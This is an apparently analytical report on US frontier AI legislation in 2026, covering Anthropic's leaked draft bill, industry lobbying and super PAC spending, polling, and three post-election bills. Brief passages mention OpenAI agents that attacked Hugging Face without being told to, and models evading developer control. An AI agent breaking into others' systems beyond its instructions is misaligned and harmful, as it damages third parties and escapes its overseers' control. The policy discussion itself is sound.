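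President Trump's opposition and the lack of an agreed text were bigger obstacles than the calendar. Either might have been enough to stop a bill, and they probably reinforced each other, since Republicans had little reason to make difficult concessions on a bill that Trump might veto. The calendar was still a real obstacle, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short working period and other priorities. But leaders can usually find time for a bill they want, and several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

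### The advocates' minimum demands

The day after that lunch, ARI (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and 19 other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter setting out the least they would accept. The signatories ranged from AI safety groups to Consumer Reports and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and made three main demands:

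- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluations should be compulsory, with more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting the first demand, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and approve evaluators' methods. It partly meets the second, since the largest developers would need an outside evaluation every six months that also covers internal use, but not necessarily one before each release. It does not meet the third, because states could not go beyond its requirements on the subjects it covers.

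That last demand is the hardest to reconcile with a bipartisan bill. Obernolte had sought preemption from the start, and for many Republicans and companies it was the main reason to support a federal law. A bill that met all the letter's demands would have given them little in return.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the Advanced AI Framework published in June. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

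Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. To block the model, the department would have to ask a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.

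Hashim (2026) judged the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The table compares both with the June framework, which had left several choices open.

| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified and independent; the government could rate and assign them | Need a licence, which the Commerce Department can revoke | Certify themselves and register with the department |
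| Grounds for blocking a model | Several, including missing documents or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of harm on a similar scale, from three named causes |
| Who can block it | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the department's request |
| What the power covers | Release and, in extreme cases, models already in use | Development, release and internal use | Release or use |
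| Court's role | Several options, including quick review of temporary orders | Reviews final orders and defers to the Secretary's judgement | Decides every question without deference |
| State frontier laws | Override narrowly, and only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Override similar rules, and stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

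The spokesperson's description was therefore only partly right. Requiring the government to sue was one of the framework's options, but the draft chose it for the most urgent cases, for which the framework had also suggested temporary orders. The draft did not turn the framework's ideas for improving evaluators into requirements. Quartz (2026) noted that the framework had also said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the framework's own proposals. The draft was hard to reconcile with that condition.

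### What the critics objected to

Bullock's objection followed from his July article, in which he wrote that if evaluators could certify themselves, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act's licences were meant to prevent this. With registration, the department would know who the evaluators were but could not reject a bad one.

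Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. This is a fair complaint, though to win, the government would already have to prove an imminent risk above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The more serious gap is that, above the threshold, the balancing instruction does not require a judge to give more weight to a risk of 50 million deaths than to a risk of 51.

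Calvin also thought the preemption clause would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. A month later, California sued OpenAI and asked for an injunction under general laws. A clause that stopped state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk could give a developer a new defence in such a case.

Hashim worried mainly that the draft could not adapt. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, and states could not do so in its place. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that by 2027 AI might be able to improve itself without human help, so the company was proposing fixed rules for a technology it expected to change quickly. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that anyone overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal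 system "that can evolve in time".

Amodei had warned in June against fixed lists of requirements. Laws usually avoid such lists by letting an agency write the rules, but that also lets hostile or careless officials change them, a risk Anthropic had particular reason to fear.

Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements for AI companies and its handling of containment failures and automated research. The last two were among the dangers that seemed most urgent after the summer, and other drafters could borrow the clauses without adopting the rest.

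### The case for going to court first

The draft's supporters could defend its most criticised feature as follows:

1. The power to take a model off the market can badly damage a company, so officials could use it to punish opponents or help friends.
2. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons, while the company was fighting another part of the government in court.
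3. Officials who must convince a judge have to produce evidence, which makes arbitrary decisions harder.
4. Congress should therefore require a court order before the government blocks a model.

The first two steps are well supported, even though nobody has shown that officials were targeting Anthropic for political reasons. The third step is plausible, but it supports some court review, not necessarily review before the model is stopped. If a model were helping someone release a virus, a few days of argument could lead to many deaths. Federal courts could shorten the delay, since they can issue temporary orders very quickly in emergencies. But a judge deciding a technical dispute in a hurry, with no duty to defer to officials or evaluators, might reasonably hesitate to shut down a product that millions of people use.

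The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness. The Secretary could stop a model immediately, but its developer might have to wait more than six weeks before a judge could hear most objections. A mistaken or vindictive order could do a lot of damage in that time.

The June framework compromised between the two with temporary orders that would expire unless a court upheld them. Congress could also set the deadline in days instead of weeks. This would let officials act on a real emergency and give a judge an early chance to stop an abuse. It is not obvious why Anthropic left it out.

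The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Hashim likewise read the text as the work of a company protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Both readings fit the text, but neither writer had direct evidence of the company's motives.

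### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics that weekend. He said the company had drafted its June ideas as a bill because policymakers wanted to see how they would look in that form, and had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. The draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped would eventually become law. Some of Amodei's recent ideas about controlling the pace of AI development were too new to include. Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

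That might answer Calvin's point about state courts. It would not by itself stop evaluators from certifying themselves, let the Commerce Department write rules, or change the test for blocking a model. Cimino suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but he objected to this one as a starting point. Legislators often bargain from the first text they see, so a weak draft can lower expectations even if its author would accept something stronger. He thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had circulated such a draft as late as September.

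The Senate talks had already stalled before the leak, so the leak did not cause Congress to miss its chance before the election. It may have made the later bargaining harder for supporters of strict rules, because a legislator who thought the FRONTIER Act went too far could now point out that even Anthropic had asked for less. Anthropic had publicly asked for more regulation than any other leading developer, but its draft gave the Commerce Department less power than the FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsor was a Republican who had supported the moratorium.

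## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion, 2023 to 2026

Companies have helped to weaken several AI bills, but in the 2026 congressional races, committees that wanted stronger AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones. Many supporters of stricter AI laws nevertheless believe that the industry's money has kept Congress from passing one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

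### Lobbying totals

Companies that lobby the federal government must disclose what they spend. OpenAI and Anthropic reported very little in 2023 and much more by 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | About $1.2 million | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | About $1.2 million | $3.53 million |

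The 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, and the 2025 estimates are calculated from the growth it reports. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly as much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

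POGO, a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. It put their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. These totals look high next to other reports. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic together at $3.17 million and Nvidia below Anthropic. Both can be right only if OpenAI spent almost nothing that quarter. Double counting could explain the difference. A company's own report should already include what it pays outside lobbying firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, so adding the firms' reports would count that money twice.

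By either count, the sums are small compared with the $5.33 billion that all organisations reported for 2025. Nobody can tell from them how much was spent on frontier safety, because the same companies also lobby about data centres, chip exports and government contracts. The totals also combine lobbying for and against rules.

### What industry pressure changed

The clearest effects are in the states, where documents connect industry objections to changes in a bill's text. California legislators dropped SB 1047's proposed regulator after Anthropic asked them to, and removed audits from SB 53 while trying to satisfy that bill's opponents. New York legislators dropped audits from their bill under similar pressure. These changes weakened all three bills, but the legislatures still passed them. Industry pressure may have led Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. OpenAI, investors and trade groups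 opposed the bill, but so did several members of Congress from his own party, and it is hard to know whose opposition mattered most.

Industry failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to override state AI laws. Blocking a federal safety bill is much easier because most bills die in committee anyway, which also makes a bill's failure weak evidence that lobbying stopped it. Congress did not act on the licensing proposals of 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic together reported only $540,000 of lobbying and OpenAI's chief executive was calling for licensing. This suggests that Congress can fail to act without an expensive campaign by the developers it would regulate, although larger companies were spending far more that year and their lobbying may have played a part.

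The growth in lobbying may partly be a response to the bills. By October 2026, members of that Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills, according to a count cited by POGO, and about half aimed to reduce harms. Companies had more to lobby about, so their spending could have risen even if it changed no votes.

### Regulatory capture

Companies can shape rules without spending much on lobbyists. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely in industries like AI, where the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies do. Officials who recognise that they know less ask for expert help, and much of the expertise is inside the companies.

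Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

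Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these practices are, and the number of people who mention a channel does not measure its effect. But the emphasis on agenda-setting fits the history of the state laws. The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require closely resemble policies that leading companies had already written. It is hard to tell from the text of a law whether this reflects regulatory capture or legislators sensibly copying the best practice they could find.

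### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about why people should be somewhat afraid of advanced AI. The following month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to run an attack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of trying to regulate open-source models out of existence.

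The charge relies on an objection critics raised to licensing in 2023. Large companies can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than small ones, so Anthropic could gain from rules that also applied to it.

Amodei replied in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He said SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said the company preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

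The exemptions are good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, because a company trying to burden start-ups with paperwork would not ask legislators to exempt them. Anthropic had also published its suggested threshold three months before Sacks complained. But a threshold stops protecting a small company once it grows into a serious competitor, and rules modelled on Anthropic's existing practices are easier for Anthropic to follow than for a rival that has to change its own. The exemptions do not fully answer LeCun either, since a large developer of open models could still be covered. Anthropic keeps the weights of its best models private, so it would lose little if open release became harder.

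Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill fits Sacks's theory poorly. A company that wanted heavy rules to burden its competitors would be unlikely to let evaluators certify themselves, or to require the government to win in court before blocking a model. The draft would also have overridden some stricter state laws, so it fits better with the kind of capture that worried Wei's experts, in which industry obtains weak rules. However, a company that sincerely wanted regulation and distrusted the officials who had restricted its models in June could have written the same text. Sacks was right that Anthropic had an interest in how the rules were written, but this does not show that the company invented the danger. Sacks also had interests of his own as a technology investor.

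### Two camps in the midterms

AI companies' executives and investors also put money into elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few leading executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups by the end of September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

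The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wanted light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

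A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to campaign for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. This condition may have had less effect than it appears to, because a group with plenty of money for lobbying and issue advertising can save other donors' money for campaigns.

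A third camp, which Gage calls AI populists, spent mainly to defeat candidates it considered too close to the industry. The table uses Gage's account of how each camp did in November.

| Network | Other backers | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic researchers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
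| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races by 6 November. Groups that wanted lighter rules spent about $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stronger ones spent $44.4 million. A different tracker, cited by Stan, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Supporters of AI regulation were therefore active in electoral politics by 2026, even if they had earlier neglected advocacy. But much of their money came from another part of the industry, and these totals exclude lobbying, on which the established technology companies still spent far more.

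### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was June's Democratic congressional primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future could claim that it had kept Bores, who wrote a frontier safety law, out of Congress. But his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so the result is hard to attribute to money alone. The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

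The industry's larger aim may have been to frighten other legislators. A legislator who watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising might decide not to write a frontier AI bill. This version of the blocking explanation is the hardest to test, because nobody would see that decision. Researchers could look for evidence of it by comparing the bills that similar legislators introduced before and after the attacks on Bores, or by interviewing legislators confidentially.

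### Money, party and the November results

After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious, spending about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and leaving more than $20 million unspent. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign and won the seat.

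Even a high success rate would not have shown that the AI committees' spending won elections, because committees can back candidates who would have won anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI committees copied, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing favourites may still buy their goodwill.

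The victories of pro-regulation groups deserve the same scepticism. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Public First's wins and losses split almost entirely along party lines. Its winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado. Four of the five Republicans on Gage's list lost, although the same network supported them. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Party seems to explain these results better than the AI donors' positions do.

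Much of the advertising was not about AI, so voters who responded to those ads were not choosing between AI policies. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The money paid for Wiener's allies to reach voters, and candidates learned that AI donors could spend millions on a single race. There is much less evidence that the money decided who won. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though his company's president was one of the largest donors.

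### What voters told pollsters

The most relevant late poll is an NBC exit poll from the November election, in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters said the same about government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Voters could choose several factors. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the result does not separate voters who feared extinction from those who were angry about electricity bills.

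Older polls asked about extinction directly. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70 percent agreed. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and the question did not refer to any drawbacks or a particular law. Voters might have answered very differently if asked about banning new models, with higher prices or slower medical research as a possible result.

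*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms from AI. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as financial instability or loss of privacy, but much more damaging if they happened. Voters wanted slower AI development than the experts did. More than half of both groups wanted international bodies or non-governmental organisations to manage the risks, and only about 26 percent of voters chose technology companies. These answers show little support for industry self-regulation, but no clear support for an American agency either. The expert sample was highly selective, since the researchers emailed 8,000 people to recruit it.

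### Why popular proposals can fail

A legislator has to consider how many people will change their vote over a bill as well as how many support it. In a hypothetical district, 70 percent of voters support a frontier safety bill and 20 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters would vote on that issue alone, a legislator who backs the bill gains 1.4 percentage points. If 10 percent of the opponents would do the same, the legislator loses 2 points. A bill with overwhelming support can therefore lose votes for its sponsor.

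The difference is larger when opponents also give money or run advertisements. Congressional leaders can also protect their members by never bringing a popular bill to the floor, so that voters have no recorded vote to punish them for. The midterms may have weakened this explanation by making AI a larger issue than it was in 2023. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

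The clearest result was on data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People can see a data centre and pay higher electricity prices because of it, and a local measure lets them act directly. A frontier safety bill offers protection from an event that most voters have never experienced, and they can influence the bill only through a representative who also has positions on taxes, abortion and war.

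Worries about children have also affected legislation more visibly than worries about extinction have. Ted Cruz's revised moratorium and the White House's later plan to override state laws both made exceptions for child protection, but not for catastrophic risk. The effect of worries about jobs is harder to judge. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and to AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". He may be right, but his remark does not separate the effects of the three fears.

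Supporters of laws on frontier AI could try to use public anger about data centres, as Senator Sanders did with his proposed moratorium. A national moratorium would limit the supply of computing power for new models, but local bans might only move data centres to other towns. Politicians could also satisfy many angry voters by lowering electricity bills without regulating frontier models.

### Whether talking about extinction helps

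Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, but participants remained much more worried about immediate harms. The result suggests that campaigners can discuss both, but that extinction may not be the best subject to start with.

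A longer argument may have a larger effect on people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then put objections to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

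The study of Soares's talk had no comparison group, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody checked their views again a month later. The audience's initial views were also far from those of most voters. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so the talk could raise that figure only slightly. Both studies measured concern about AI, but neither measured whether participants would support a particular bill or change their vote because of it.

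## Three bills after the midterm elections, November and December 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, so from January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the House floor. They will still need Republican votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. By 4 December, members had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, each stricter in some respect than anything Congress had been negotiating before the election.

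### What the election changed

Until January, Republican leaders can stop a frontier AI bill by not scheduling it. Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, spent much of 2025 trying to override state AI laws. Both will lose their posts in January. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz, and House Democrats will be able to pass a bill without Republican votes.

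The veto is harder to overcome. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and gained more than 40 in 2026, so they would still need roughly 30 House Republicans and a large group of Republican senators.

Bills from late 2026 also have little time left. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of an AI safety package, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill will expire when that Congress ends about a month later, so its text is in practice a draft for 2027. Mitt Romney's frontier bill came similarly late, in December 2024, but Romney was retiring. Schiff's term runs until January 2031, so he can reintroduce his bill.

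### What each bill would do

Hashim and colleagues write that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call the lack of an override "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". As recently as September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft also included a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm.

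Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident reporting rules for catastrophic risk. ARI had objected that the ban would take effect immediately, while the private evaluators meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up. It also feared that imprecise wording could block state laws protecting patients and consumers. The revision leaves stronger state laws in force, which removes most of the reason for these objections.

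ARI's other complaint was that the July bill let developers decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat. The revision addresses this complaint less well because it still contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials could block a dangerous model, but no federal rule would specify in advance how safe a developer's model had to be.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give officials the authority to block a release, so a developer that heard nothing could go ahead, but under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait. An understaffed agency would therefore let risky models through under Trahan's bill and delay safe ones under Schiff's. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least make the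 requirement public, whereas the White House has kept its testing framework secret.

The third proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models.

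In the table, a dash means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards |
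| New liability | — | — | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on the pace of capability growth | No | No | Yes, if CAISI requires them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Start | — | — | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |

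The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would suit a case like the July attack, because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI did not tell its agents to break in. The rule fits deliberate misuse less well. If a model helps a terrorist with a weapon, it has done what its user intended, so victims might have to rely on other law.

### Limits on the pace of development

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act deals with AI systems that do AI research. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. It could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

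A limit on inputs would be the easier kind to check. Training compute is the obvious input, but a developer can also get more out of each operation by improving its algorithms. Roughly:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose CAISI let a company double its training compute each year. If its algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, its effective compute would grow sixfold. If AI agents doing research raised that efficiency gain to tenfold, effective compute would grow twentyfold, and the company would still be within its limit. A cap on training compute alone would therefore be weakest when AI was speeding up research the most, which is the situation the clause is meant for. CAISI could also try to limit other inputs, such as the compute a company devotes to those agents.

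A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but capabilities are hard to measure. A developer could stay within its limit on the chosen tests while its models improved quickly at something else.

Human oversight may be the most practical of the three controls. CAISI could, for example, require a named employee to approve every change that AI agents propose to a training run. The word "meaningful" would be important, because an employee who approves a thousand changes a day is not really checking them.

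CAISI's director could decide not to ask for any bounds. If the director did ask, the companies would specify them, so effective limits would depend on CAISI rejecting loose ones. Speaker Johnson's objection that China would catch up is stronger here than it was against the July FRONTIER Act, because a strict bound would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. CAISI could set generous bounds at first and tighten them if other countries agreed to do the same.

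### The 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues consider the start date the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer, so the Act's limits on automated research could take effect after the self-improvement they are meant to control has begun.

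The government would need some time to write standards and hire people skilled enough to test the world's best models, especially since AI companies compete for the same people. California's law could take effect three months after the governor signed it because large developers already published safety frameworks and the state did not have to test anything. But not every federal measure needs the same delay. Congress could start incident reporting within weeks and give CAISI longer to prepare for testing.

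The emergency power is supposed to cover this gap, and Jacobs describes it as applying when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). For the first 18 months, however, the Commerce Secretary might have to decide which models met that description without the embedded evaluators or the federal standards. The department was in much the same position in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons.

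The dates also affect who would use each power. If the bill were signed in mid-2027, President Trump's officials could issue emergency orders for about a year and a half, but his successor would run nearly all of the testing programme. A Democrat who distrusts the administration might prefer the reverse.

### Where the ideas came from

Only a few of the ideas in these bills have a documented source. The clearest case is a separate, milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately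 slow automated AI development.

The pace limits in the SAFE AI Act resemble that request, but the sponsors' announcement does not connect the two. The employees asked for international work on tools, while the act would let one country's officials impose binding limits on companies immediately.

In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard about the existential threat for years. He called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions and said legislation should make them compulsory. He took the idea from others, though he did not name them. The SAFE AI Act follows the suggestion more literally than Schiff's own bill does, since it would put evaluators inside the companies. But those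 evaluators would work for the government, so they may not be the kind of monitor he had in mind.

Trahan took the idea of relying on outside verifiers from her own July bill. That bill would have a Commerce Department under secretary license independent verification organisations and oversee their work (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

For most of the other provisions there is only resemblance:

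- Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, and the MONITOR Act would create something close to one.
- OpenAI's June blueprint would have had CAISI test models before release but not block them. The SAFE AI Act pairs government testing with a power to block.
- In July a House bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. The SAFE AI Act gives a similar power to the Commerce Secretary.
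- Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate in September for government standards, compulsory independent evaluation and a federal floor. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands.

Some of these similarities probably arose because people who work on AI policy read one another's proposals. Legislators could also have come up with several of the shared ideas independently after the summer's incidents, since a power to switch off a dangerous model is a fairly obvious response to a model that has attacked another company.

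The strictest provisions probably did not come from Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have required a court order to block a model. Hashim had warned in October that the draft could prevent stronger regulation. That had not happened by early December, at least among the members who were writing bills.

### Which committees should lead

Frontier AI falls under several committees, and committees guard their jurisdiction. The July FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. Either committee can hold up its part of a bill unless the Speaker sets a time limit. The SAFE AI Act could need even more approvals, because the House Judiciary Committee usually handles liability. Beyer said the bill's sponsors were working with the "committees of jurisdiction" and still wanted comments on the text.

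The choice of committee could change the law as well as delay it. A judiciary committee is more likely to focus on lawsuits, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal did in 2023, while a homeland security committee is more likely to focus on emergency shutdowns. A bill's drafters can influence which committee gets it by choosing which department to put in charge.

In October, Senator Cantwell published six principles for governing AI, covering both catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). As chair, she could start from those principles instead of Schiff's bill. A broader law might attract senators who care more about other harms from AI, but it would also give opponents more to object to.

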